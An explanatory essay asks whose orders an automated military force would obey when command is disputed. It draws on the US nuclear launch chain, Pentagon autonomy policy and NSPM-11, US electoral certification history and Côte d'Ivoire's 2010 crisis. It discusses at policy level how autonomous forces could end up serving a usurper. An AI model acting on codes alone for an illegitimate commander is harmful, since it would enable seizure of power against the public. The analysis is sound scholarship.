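# Whose orders automated forces obey when command is disputed

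## How armed forces know whose orders to follow

Armed forces work through a chain of command. Each soldier takes orders from a superior, who takes orders from someone higher, and the chain ends in one person or office. In many republics this is the president, as commander-in-chief. It is usually clear who holds the position, but sometimes two people claim it at once, or its holder is unconscious in a hospital or refuses to leave when the term ends. Soldiers have faced many such situations, and what they did often decided who governed afterwards. An automated force, in which software carries out movement and the use of force with few or no people between the order and the act, would have no soldiers to decide whom to obey. Which claimant it obeyed would depend on what its builders had written into it before the dispute began, and on who could rewrite it.

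Suppose a drone unit guards the government quarter of a capital. Its control software receives an order to close the roads around parliament, then four minutes later an order to open them and return to base. Both messages carry correct codes, and both senders sign as commander-in-chief. One sender is a president who lost an election, calls the result void and has not handed in his codes. The other took the oath of office the night before and got her codes an hour later.

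Both orders are authentic, meaning that each provably comes from its stated sender. Engineers can check authenticity very well with digital signatures. The sender's device combines the message with a secret key to produce a number, and the receiver uses a matching public key to confirm that someone with the secret key sent exactly this message. The check does not show whether that person is still president.

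At most one of the orders is authorized, because an authorized order must come from someone who holds the office that may give it. A lawful order must be authorized, and the law must also permit what it commands. If the old president is still the president, he may perhaps have the drones close some roads, but he may not have them fire on members of parliament. Even a harmless order, such as one to return to base and recharge, is not lawful if the woman who gave it holds no office.

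Legitimate authority belongs to the person or institution that the constitution entitles to command, not to an order itself or to whoever holds the codes or the buildings. Even a sitting president can lack it. A president sworn in because of a forged vote count occupies the palace, signs decrees and has every ministry's cooperation, while someone else has the constitutional right to the office. Normally one person has the codes, the office and the right to command, so a soldier who checks the codes has in effect checked all three. In a dispute, different people may hold them, so valid codes no longer show who is entitled to command, and the codes are the only one of the three that a machine can check from the message alone.

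### Title, fitness and conduct

Disputes over a leader's authority come in three kinds, and different evidence would settle each. In a dispute over title, two people claim the same office, and the relevant facts are votes, certificates and court rulings. In a dispute over fitness, everybody agrees who holds the office but not whether that person can do the job after, say, a stroke or a psychotic episode. The evidence is medical, and many constitutions name the people who may pass power to a deputy. In a dispute over conduct, nobody doubts that the leader holds the office and is mentally fit for it, but opponents accuse him of using it against the constitution, for example by shutting the legislature or cancelling the next election. Political scientists call it a self-coup when a leader who came to office lawfully seizes unlawful power in this way.

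These kinds of dispute can overlap. Plotters who want the leader's office have an obvious reason to announce that the leader is ill. A legislature may remove a president for breaking the constitution, and if he denies that the vote was valid, a dispute over conduct can become a dispute over title within a day.

Human soldiers have a few ways to respond when command is in doubt. If they don't know who is entitled to command, they can stall. Units stay in barracks while commanders call one another to find out which side the others favor, then join the side that seems likely to win. If they doubt a leader's fitness, an officer who receives a strange order can ask the sender to repeat it, call the defence minister, or claim that carrying it out will take until tomorrow. If they doubt a leader's conduct, some refuse, most plausibly when ordered to shoot at their own citizens, and others obey.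 Many armies require soldiers to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, but that rule concerns the content of an order, so it gives little guidance to a lieutenant who receives ordinary orders while the president's claim to office is disputed.

Automation would preserve some of these behaviours more easily than others. Engineers can program a waiting period or a request for confirmation, although when command is disputed the request may go to one of the claimants. Refusal could survive as a rule written in advance or as a disposition trained into an AI model. Waiting to see who wins is harder to preserve. Software can wait, but soldiers' waiting consists of thousands of separate guesses, each influenced by rumour, loyalty and fear of a court martial, and a claimant has to win over many of the people making them. A force that runs one program responds the same way everywhere, which is the core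 of the argument that automation makes coups easier. However, soldiers who wait for a winner will follow a usurper if he looks strong enough, and soldiers who back different claimants end up shooting at each other.

### The US nuclear order

The decades-old system for ordering the use of American nuclear weapons already comes close to acting on codes alone. The president has sole authority to order their use, which means he may consult advisers but needs no one else's consent. The outline of the system is public, though much of the detail is secret.

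A military aide stays near the president with the nuclear briefcase, or "football", which holds descriptions of prepared strike options and the means to communicate a choice. The president separately has a card of codes, the "biscuit". To order a strike, the president contacts the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon or one of its backups. The senior officer on duty reads out a short group of letters as a challenge, and the president answers with the matching response from the card. If the response is right, the command center sends the crews a short coded message with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. In an underground launch center, two missile officers decode the message, compare its authentication code with one from a locked safe, and turn their keys together. Land-based missiles could leave their silos within minutes of the president's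 decision.

Every check in that sequence concerns identity or codes. The challenge and response show the duty officer that the caller has the president's card. The comparison in the launch center shows the crew that the message came from the command center. Two officers have to act together so that a single rogue officer cannot launch, but this does not protect against a president who is rogue or delirious. Military lawyers have reviewed the prepared plans, so the crew has some reason to presume that the order's content is lawful, but it does not learn why the president wants the strike at that time. Nobody in the sequence is responsible for checking whether the caller is of sound mind or is still the president. Other people decide beforehand who holds the office, and the system reflects their decision only through whose card works.

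The procedure checks codes rather than the president's claim to office because enemy missiles may already be in the air. Stopping to examine that claim could leave the country unable to respond, and an enemy could try to provoke the delay. But the people in the chain, though trained to follow the procedure mechanically, can still depart from it. A duty officer who hears slurred speech on the line can stall, whatever the manual requires. An automated force built on the same plan would still check the codes but would have no officer who could stall.

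### How far automation has gone

As of December 2026, no country has, on the public record, deployed a fully automated force. In March the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack a target without manual human control, as "not yet in widespread development". The public evidence of such weapons concerns single drones. On July 6 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation relayed in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), human operators directed the drone towards the station, and an onboard computer then chose what to hit, apparently some propane tanks. The people who ordered the flight could still have considered who was in charge in Moscow.

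American military doctrine now envisages more autonomy than current practice involves. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg reporters reviewed it and found a new chapter on the future, which envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates the action. The chapter also includes the view that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output and leaves commanders responsible for the results. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", which is consistent with the doctrine because he was describing the present. Admiral Frank Bradley,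 the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see AI determining what to hit in the future, provided that humans had confidence in where the violence would fall, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

When command is disputed, a soldier who has to start each action can hold up a doubtful order by doing nothing. If his job changes to monitoring, each action goes ahead unless he steps in to stop it, so hesitating no longer delays the order.

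For the same reason, targeting software matters as well as drones. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That software does the work of the people who used to turn an order into a strike. If it takes over their decisions, there is much less chance that anyone will hesitate over an order, even where a pilot still steers the aircraft.

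The US military is also changing its organisation. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and set up a team, Project Agincourt, to build it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the aim as combining the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent obtained a November 30 memo in which the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised to give the president a name for the first permanent commander by January 7, 2027, and to reach an initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army has given the most detail about its plans.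 Its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles and resupply boats by fiscal year 2028, the National Law Review reports. The administration asked Congress for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

The command is still a proposal, and accounts differ on what it would take to create it. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorization in statute. According to the National Law Review, the president can establish one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though the special budget and acquisition powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. Precedent supports the second view, since Trump re-established US Space Command that way in 2019. West and Strasiser evidently do not intend to wait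 for Congress. They wrote that if it does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

None of this would put a machine at the top of the chain of command or give the president a new way to bypass the generals and command drones directly. The Senate's version of such a command would employ its forces "through other combatant commands". But a single headquarters with influence over the design of unmanned systems in every service might write one common rule about whose orders count. Nobody has publicly proposed such a rule so far.

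The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 would forbid using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the draft would still allow AI to help with nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The House committee's version of the defense bill is sparer and leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-November the two chambers had not agreed on a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected the bill to "get resolved at the same time" as defense spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). No report of a final vote had appeared by the start of December, so the ban is still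 a proposal. If it passes, it will require a human to make the decision but will not specify which human.

### Directive 3000.09 and the chain of command in NSPM-11

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require manual control or a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. A person need only assess the circumstances and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. So if a commander sent out a drone unit on Monday and the presidency fell into dispute on Tuesday, the requirement for human judgment would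 already have been met. The requirement also does not address whether the person who made the judgment had the right to command.

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the policy to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what safeguards he planned if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment.

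The 90 days ran out on September 3. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treated the update as pending in late July, and *Trump's AI mandate*, in the Washington Examiner, still offered the Pentagon advice on it in the week of the deadline. No revised text had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the one outsiders can read. A revision may still exist, since the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April and the public learned of it only through Bloomberg.

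Whoever writes the update will need a definition of "chain of command", and section 6(e) of NSPM-11 has one. It defines the chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom "authority, direction, and control is exercised to accomplish a lawful objective". "Succession" here most naturally means a line of people down which authority passes, rather than the order in which a vice president and others replace a president. The word "individuals" is useful because, on a plain reading, it excludes software from the chain. "Lawful objective" is also useful, but it requires only that the goal be lawful, and an order can pursue a lawful goal by unlawful means.

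The phrase "properly designated" is the difficulty, because Trump's memorandum does not specify who makes the designation or who decides when two people each claim to have been designated. For the drone unit outside parliament, the definition covers whether orders are authorized and partly covers whether they are lawful, but it assumes that the authority behind them is legitimate. The neighbouring definitions do not resolve this. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability is the ability to shape its behavior towards "a given set of objectives". The rightful president and a usurper could have both abilities in equal measure, and a drone force could meet every technical standard in the memorandum while serving either of them.

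A memorandum about buying and using AI would not normally set out the law of presidential succession. Its drafters could reasonably rely on the Constitution and the statutes for that. Human officers can do the same, because they know roughly what "respect the chain of command" means and can argue about the rest in a crisis. But if an engineer has to turn that phrase into a specification, the software needs an entry for who is at the top today and a rule for changing it.

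Two former US national security officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and both find gaps similar to this one. Nguyen asks who has the authority to set the limits of lawful use: the AI company, the executive on its own reading of the law, the courts or Congress. He is writing about the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic rather than a contested presidency, but the phrase "lawful objective" raises the same question. Horowitz approves of the idea of a human chain that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier. He adds that such a framework works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks, and in a dispute over conduct, one side denies that they do.

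Someone higher in the chain of command designates each person below the top. The voters designate the person at the top, together with the officials who count their votes and certify a winner. NSPM-11 contains no instructions for what to do if they disagree.

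## How an election makes a new commander-in-chief

In the United States, officials turn the voters' choice into a commander-in-chief over about ten weeks, through a chain of documents. Each official relies on a paper that someone earlier in the chain signed. The rules come from the Constitution and title 3 of the US Code, which the National Archives reprints in *Legal Provisions Relevant to the Electoral College Process*. For the election of 2028 they give this timetable:

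| Step | Who acts | Document | Date | How rival versions could arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote and state count | State and local election officials | Official totals | Vote on November 7, 2028; each state sets its own deadline for the count | A recount or a court ruling changes the totals |
| Naming of electors | The governor, or another official named in state law | Certificate of ascertainment | By December 13 | A court orders a different certificate, or two people claim to be governor |
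| Electors' vote | The electors, in their own states | Certificate of vote | December 19 | The losing side's electors also meet and sign |
| Count in Congress | Both houses; the vice president presides | Announced result, entered in each house's Journal | January 6, 2029, a Saturday | The two Journals differ |
| Oath | The president-elect | None needed | By noon on January 20 | Two people take the oath |
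| Start of term | Nobody; it happens by law | None | Noon on January 20, a Saturday | Two people hold code cards |

Americans vote for electors, 538 in all, rather than directly for a president. After the polls close, officials in each state check and add up the votes, a step called the canvass. The governor then signs a certificate of ascertainment, which lists the winning electors and the vote totals and must carry the state seal and at least one security feature. The governor sends it to the Archivist of the United States, whose staff check that it has everything the statute requires and publish it. A state can issue two certificates without any wrongdoing. Georgia issued one on November 20, 2020, and an amended one on December 7, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024).

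The electors meet in their own states and sign six copies of their votes, each with the governor's certificate attached. One copy goes to the vice president, as president of the Senate. The others go to the state's chief election officer, the Archivist and a federal judge as spares. If a state's votes have not reached Washington by December 27, the vice president has to ask the state for a spare, and a messenger can fetch the judge's copy.

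On January 6 the vice president opens the sets in alphabetical order of states and hands them to four members of Congress, the tellers, who check them and read out the votes. A candidate with a majority, normally 270, wins. Under the statute, the vice president's announcement of the totals is "a sufficient declaration" of who has won. The states have already certified their results by then, so Congress only counts them, although Americans often call this session the certification. Congress can change the date, as it did in 2013, when January 6 fell on a Sunday.

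### Noon on January 20

None of these steps transfers command. The Twentieth Amendment ends the old president's term at noon on January 20, whether or not he has conceded or left the White House. His successor's term begins at the same moment, though the Constitution requires the new president to take the oath before using the powers of the office. The old president does not stay on while a dispute continues, so an army that kept obeying him after noon because nobody had clearly replaced him would be obeying a private citizen.

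The nuclear codes change over at about the same time. Usually both presidents are on the inaugural platform, and one military aide hands the briefcase to another without a word, as former vice president Dick Cheney recalled in a documentary that TheBlaze quotes by way of NBC News. In 2021 Donald Trump stayed away, so the military needed two working sets. One briefcase and Trump's code card were in Florida, and another set waited for Joe Biden at the Capitol, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. Trump's codes stopped working at noon, and Biden's were to start working once he had taken the oath. The military had duplicates because it keeps at least three or four identical briefcases, as the nuclear weapons expert Stephen Schwartz explained in The War Zone's *The Nuclear Football Is Now Following President Joe Biden Around*.

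The Pentagon would not discuss the arrangements, so outsiders cannot tell whether that description is exact to the minute. If it is, the outgoing and incoming presidents both have working cards for a few minutes when the oath is taken early, and neither has one for a time when it is taken late.

In a disputed election, a few minutes' overlap would matter less than whose card is switched on. The people who manage the codes have to know that name in advance. In 2021 they could take it from the announcement in Congress two weeks earlier. If the chain had produced two names, they would have had to pick one themselves or wait for someone to tell them which to use.

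### Rival returns from 1876 to 2021

The election of 1876 produced two claimants to the presidency. The Democrat Samuel Tilden had 184 undisputed electoral votes, one short of a majority, and the Republican Rutherford Hayes had 165. The other 20 came from Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and Oregon, and Congress received conflicting returns from all four. In Louisiana, two men claimed to be governor, and each signed a certificate for his own party's electors. The Constitution provides that the votes "shall then be counted" but does not specify who chooses between two sets. Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats controlled the House, so letting either chamber choose would in effect have settled the election.

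In January 1877 Congress referred the disputed electoral votes to a commission of five senators, five representatives and five Supreme Court justices. The plan was for seven Republicans, seven Democrats and one independent, Justice David Davis. But the Illinois legislature elected Davis to the Senate, he declined to serve on the commission, and a Republican justice, Joseph Bradley, took his place. The commission voted eight to seven to award all 20 disputed votes to Hayes. Its majority refused to examine whether state officials had counted honestly, reasoning that Congress had to accept a state's official returns. The rulings stood unless both houses rejected them, so the Democratic House could not overturn them alone. Congress finished the count on March 2, two days before the new term began, and Hayes won by 185 to 184.

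Ten years later, Congress passed the Electoral Count Act of 1887 to avoid having to improvise again. If a state settled its own disputes at least six days before the electors met, under laws it already had on election day, Congress was to treat the result as conclusive. If a state sent two returns and the houses disagreed about them, the one with the governor's certificate counted. However, only one senator and one representative were needed to force both houses to debate an objection, and the Act left the vice president's powers open to dispute.

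In 1961, Hawaii submitted two conflicting electoral returns, both in good faith. The state had first certified Richard Nixon's electors, then finished a recount in late December that put John F. Kennedy ahead. Both slates had voted on the proper day, but the certificate for Kennedy's electors was dated January 4. Nixon, who presided over the count as vice president, suggested accepting the later certificate "without the intent of establishing a precedent", and nobody objected. The concession was easy to make because Nixon had lost the national election with or without Hawaii's three votes.

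In 2020, Trump supporters in seven states that Biden had won signed documents in the form of electors' certificates and sent them to Washington. Trump and some of his lawyers wanted Vice President Mike Pence to use the supposed conflict to reject Biden's votes or delay the count. The Congressional Research Service explains that officials kept these papers out of the joint session because no governor had certified the would-be electors. As Pence opened each genuine set, he stated that it was the only one with a certificate from a state authority attached. If a governor had signed for the losing side, that check would not have settled the matter, and Congress would have faced a dispute closer to that of 1876.

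Most scholars already thought Pence had no power to choose. The Heritage Foundation's essay on the counting clause describes a consensus that Congress settles such disputes and that the vice president's role is "essentially ministerial", though it notes that some scholars disagree. On January 6, 2021, Republicans in Congress objected to the votes of Arizona and Pennsylvania, and a mob stormed the Capitol during the debate on Arizona. Both houses rejected both objections and completed the count overnight.

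### The reform of 2022

The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 greatly reduces the number of people who can create a rival document with legal force. Congress must now treat a governor's timely certificate as conclusive unless a court orders a replacement before the electors meet. A candidate with a claim under federal law can sue in a special three-judge court and appeal directly to the Supreme Court. The final order is due by the day before the electors vote, so if a governor certified the wrong candidate on the last permitted day in 2028, December 13, the courts would have until December 18. No candidate had used this procedure when the Congressional Research Service described it in December 2024.

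An objection in Congress now needs the signatures of one-fifth of each house, usually 20 senators and 87 representatives. In 2021, the Arizona objection had eight senators and 59 representatives when it was made, and the Pennsylvania objection had one senator and 78 representatives, so neither would have been debated under the new rule. Members can object only on the grounds that the state did not lawfully certify its electors or that an elector's vote was not "regularly given". Congress can reject a vote only if both houses agree. The vice president has "solely ministerial duties" and no power to settle disputes over certificates or votes.

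Congress gave up some accuracy to get this certainty. Hawaii's 1960 recount would probably come too late under today's rules, because only a court order issued before the electors meet can override a certificate. Nixon's electors would be counted even though Kennedy had won the state.

The Act also depends heavily on governors. The legal scholar Derek Muller, whom the Congressional Research Service cites, argues that the Act gives governors a clear duty to certify, which state courts can enforce by ordering them to sign. That should work well against a governor who stalls, but less well against one who defies the court, because the Act does not name anyone else to sign.

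The Act also does not define "regularly given". Muller and another scholar, Richard Pildes, take the phrase to cover only problems that arise after a state has appointed its electors, such as an elector who votes under duress. Members of Congress have applied it much more broadly, invoking it in 2005 over long lines at polling places in Ohio and in 2021 over a court-extended voter registration deadline in Arizona. The scholars' reading seems better, but Congress would be the first to judge whether it had followed the rule, and it is unclear whether any court would overrule it.

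The choice between the two grounds could decide the election. Suppose one candidate has 275 electoral votes, her opponent has 263, and both houses reject ten of hers. If they find that the state did not lawfully certify those electors, the total number of electors drops to 528 and her remaining 265 votes are still a majority. If they find that the votes were not regularly given, the total stays at 538, she falls short of the 270 she needs, and the House of Representatives picks the president.

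The Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own rules. Scholars have long disagreed about whether a statute can bind later members, so it is uncertain whether one from 2022 can bind those who meet in 2029.

### If nobody has qualified by noon

If no candidate has a majority of the electoral votes, the House chooses the president from the top three, with one vote for each state's delegation and 26 needed to win. The Senate chooses the vice president from the top two. If the House is still deadlocked on January 20, the vice president-elect acts as president under the Twentieth Amendment until a president has qualified, that is, met the legal requirements to take office.

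If there is no vice president-elect either, the Presidential Succession Act passes the job to the Speaker of the House, who must first resign from Congress. Next comes the president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, and then the members of the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state. Whoever steps in because of a failed election acts only until a president or vice president qualifies. (The Twenty-fifth Amendment covers a president who is in office but too ill to serve.)

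The succession rules are written so that somebody is always in command, but they apply only if nobody has qualified, and no official is responsible for certifying that. Suppose Congress declares one candidate elected, and her opponent calls the count unlawful and takes his own oath. The Speaker might then argue that neither has qualified and that he is acting president. With three claimants, the written line of succession would be little help to an officer deciding whose code card to activate.

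The Speaker's position might also be in doubt. A new House takes office on January 3 and has to elect a Speaker before it does anything else, which took four days in 2023. Article II of the Constitution lets Congress place "officers" in the line of succession, and some scholars argue that members of Congress are not officers. This objection is weaker after a failed election, because the Twentieth Amendment then lets Congress decide which "person" acts as president.

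### Two winners in Côte d'Ivoire

No state authority backed the false certificates of 2020, but in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, two official bodies with powers over the election named different winners.

Rebels had held the north since 2002, and the presidential election was supposed to complete a peace process and reunite the country. In the runoff on November 28, President Laurent Gbagbo faced Alassane Ouattara, a former prime minister whose support was strongest in the north. By law, the Independent Electoral Commission had three days to announce provisional results, and the Constitutional Council would then proclaim the final ones.

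The commission split, security forces tightened their "protection" of its headquarters, and the commission missed the deadline. On the afternoon of December 2 its president, Youssouf Bakayoko, announced at a hotel in Abidjan that Ouattara had won with 54.1% of the vote. That evening the head of the Constitutional Council, Paul Yao N'Dré, declared the announcement void because it was late. The next day the Council cancelled the vote in nine northern departments and proclaimed Gbagbo the winner with 51.45%. N'Dré was Gbagbo's ally, but the Council did have the power to rule on election disputes, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Violence feared as Ivory Coast election results are reversed* (2010).

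The United Nations also had to judge the result, because Ivorian leaders had asked it in a 2005 peace agreement to certify their elections. The task fell to Choi Young-jin, the head of the UN mission. On December 3 Choi (2010), in *Statement on the Certification of the Result of the Second Round*, declared Ouattara the winner and wrote that the Council's decision had "no factual basis".

Five days later Choi explained how he knew who had won. On election night 721 UN staff had phoned in the results posted at selected polling stations, and 19 others had collected the totals from the regional electoral commissions. Then 120 staff, working in shifts around the clock, had checked some 20,000 tally sheets one by one for signs of fraud. The three methods gave nearly the same result. Gbagbo's side complained that its representatives had not signed some of the northern tally sheets, so Choi excluded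 every such sheet from the disputed departments, and Ouattara still won. Gbagbo's side also complained that violence had kept northerners from voting, but turnout had been 81%, and UN reports showed fewer violent acts in the north than in the west.

That is strong evidence about the votes, though it comes from the UN's own account of its work. Choi's legal position was weaker, because he was in effect overruling the body whose decision was final under Ivorian law. He answered that the Ivorian government had accepted his role as certifier. The Council's critics also had an argument under Ivorian law. International IDEA's *What remedies are available in the first instance?* reproduces the 2012 version of article 64 of the electoral code, which says the Council cancels the election if it finds irregularities serious enough to affect the overall result. On that wording, the Council arguably should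 have ordered a new vote instead of discarding votes from the north and declaring a winner from the rest.

Both men took the oath on December 4, Gbagbo at the presidential palace and Ouattara at the hotel, where UN troops protected him. Most foreign governments recognized Ouattara, but the army sided with Gbagbo. Its chief, General Philippe Mangou, told him on state television that the officers were "ready to carry out any mission that he wants to give us", RTÉ reported. It is hard to tell how much the Council's ruling influenced the army's decision. A lieutenant later claimed to TIME that Mangou and his family had effectively been hostages since November.

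The standoff lasted four months. By March Ouattara had made the northern rebels his government's official army by decree, under the name Republican Forces, so each president now had an army. That month the Republican Forces swept south and met little resistance, partly because many of Gbagbo's regular soldiers deserted or would not fight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Côte d’Ivoire Post-Gbagbo* (2011). On March 30 Mangou took refuge with the South African ambassador, but within days he was back with Gbagbo's forces, as the Irish Examiner's *Chief rejoins army as Ivory Coast awaits final battle* reported. On April 11 Ouattara's troops captured Gbagbo, after UN and French helicopters attacked the heavy weapons at his compound. The next day Mangou and other generals swore loyalty to Ouattara, and Mangou ordered his soldiers back to work under the new president, according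 to VOA's *Gbagbo Army Officials Pledge Support to Ouattara* (2011).

The Congressional Research Service counts at least 462 deaths by March 25 and cites estimates of several thousand in total. About a million people had fled their homes by then. Fighters on both sides killed civilians. The UN's role in the outcome remained controversial, and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev openly questioned its impartiality.

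The Ivorian army could have cited an official document to justify obeying either Gbagbo or Ouattara. An automated force would have fought for Gbagbo if its builders had programmed it to follow the Constitutional Council, and for Ouattara if they had programmed it to follow the electoral commission or the UN.

### What a certificate can prove

A certificate is good evidence that a particular body declared a particular result on a particular date. American certificates are especially easy to check because they carry a seal, exist in several copies and are open to public inspection. These checks can expose a forgery or a certificate issued by people who hold no office, which is how the false certificates of 2020 failed.

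Proof that the announcements were authentic could not have settled the Ivorian dispute, because nobody doubted that Bakayoko and N'Dré had made them. The two sides disagreed about which body had final authority over the result. Louisiana's certificates in 1876 raised the same problem. To know which governor's signature counted, Congress had to know who the governor was, and that depended on an earlier disputed election.

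A certificate's reliability also depends on the independence of whoever issues it. In early May 2011 the Constitutional Council, still under N'Dré, proclaimed Ouattara president. The ballots had not changed since December, but Gbagbo was now under arrest and Ouattara's forces held Abidjan.

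## Checks on presidential nuclear orders in 1974 and 2021

A certificate helps only when people dispute who holds an office. In August 1974 and January 2021, everyone in the Pentagon knew who the president was, but some senior people there doubted, or later claimed to have doubted, that he was fit to give orders. No official certifies a president's fitness. Because the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, an order from Richard Nixon in his last week in office or Donald Trump in his last two weeks would have counted as authorized whatever state he was in.

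Memos and sworn testimony document what officials did to check presidential nuclear orders in 2021. The evidence for 1974 is much weaker, because most of the story seems to come from one man.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch nuclear missiles. He asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that checks prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim, according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*. The instructor asked him to put the question in writing. In his letter, part of which he later read aloud for Radiolab (2017), Hering wrote that he might someday have to launch weapons "as a result of an invalid, unlawful order".

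The Air Force took Hering off the course. He appealed to a board of inquiry, arguing that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed a way to recognize them. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". The board recommended his discharge. After two years of appeals, he left the service without the promotion to lieutenant colonel he had expected, and became a long-haul truck driver.

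The letter dates from the time, and the New York Times reported the board's recommendation. The rest of the story comes from Hering's recollections, which Ron Rosenbaum collected for Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). Hering worked as a counselor for the Salvation Army, volunteered on a suicide line and lived alone with a cat for 16 months. He told Rosenbaum that he had thought his actions were proper "but felt shame", and that he would ask the question again.

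The Air Force had some reason not to want launch crews asking whether the president was sane. A crew underground has minutes to act and no access to him. If every crew could demand proof of his sanity, some would fire and others would not, and an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate at all. Crews are poorly placed to make this check, so somebody higher up has to do it, but nobody told Hering who that was. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later studied nuclear command for Congress, told Rosenbaum that "no one has yet come up with an answer".

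Hering had also conflated the president's sanity with the lawfulness of the order, and a launch officer could verify neither.

### What Schlesinger told the generals in 1974

Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal on August 9, 1974. In the usual story, as Time tells it, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had shortly before ordered the military to clear certain presidential orders, especially nuclear ones, with him or with Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016) quotes a version that adds that Nixon was drinking heavily and calls the instruction "completely extralegal".

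The first press reports appeared about two weeks after the resignation and cited unnamed Pentagon officials. According to these reports, Schlesinger had asked General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to monitor orders to military units from any source, in case Nixon or his aides bypassed the Pentagon and called on troops to block the constitutional process. The original story was mainly about soldiers in Washington, and nuclear weapons became central to it in later retellings.

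Joseph Laitin, a government spokesman, recalled telephoning Schlesinger to ask whether a president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons without his defense secretary knowing, and what would happen if Nixon refused to leave office and called in troops. "Whose orders would be obeyed in a crisis?" he asked. Schlesinger said "Nice talking to you" and hung up. The passage is quoted on the Straight Dope Message Board, apparently from an article that Seymour Hersh published in The Atlantic in 1983. If Laitin remembered correctly, Schlesinger had been asked the question, but this is not evidence that he gave the military an instruction.

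History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* disputes the story. It finds no document that confirms the instruction and no other official who supported Schlesinger's version, and it concludes that the story came from Schlesinger himself. It does find three messages to commanders. On August 8, Brown told them to be more watchful but, puzzlingly, not to rush to carry out the order. Two messages followed on August 9 in Schlesinger's name, one passing on the thanks of the new president, Gerald Ford, and the other promising Ford the military's full support.

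Officers who spoke to the historian in the 1980s had disliked these messages. Admiral Thomas Moorer, Brown's predecessor as chairman, called Schlesinger's "ridiculous", because no officer could act outside the chain of command. General Bruce Palmer found it "insulting to our uniformed men and women". But they were complaining about an open message sent to everyone, so their complaints don't show whether Schlesinger had also spoken privately to Brown. Brown could have confirmed or denied this, but he died in 1978.

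The missing paperwork is also weak evidence, because officials would not have wanted an instruction to hold up the president's orders on file. They did record the regular nuclear business of those days. On August 9, Ford sent Schlesinger a memorandum that put into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency, under procedures dating from the Eisenhower administration, according to the *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

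The Pentagon's official history, from the OSD Historical Office, credits Schlesinger with "ensuring" that Nixon gave the military no improper orders. This claim is strange because a defense secretary might ensure that nobody carried out an improper order, but he could hardly stop Nixon from giving one. The historian also found no evidence, beyond Schlesinger's own remarks, that Nixon or his staff had considered using the military to stay in office.

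Schlesinger most likely only asked Brown to watch for strange orders and tell him about them. There is no good evidence that he firmly instructed the nuclear command posts to divert launch orders, and nobody tested whether they would have followed such an instruction.

### January 2021

On January 3, 2021, all ten living former defense secretaries published a letter in the Washington Post. They wrote that the time for questioning the election results had passed, that the armed forces had no role in deciding the outcome, and that officials who used them for that purpose might face criminal penalties. They addressed Christopher Miller, the acting secretary, by name. Trump had appointed him in November after firing Mark Esper, one of the signers. The letter had no legal force, but through it serving officers could learn in advance that former secretaries from both parties would consider an order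 to use the military to decide the election unlawful.

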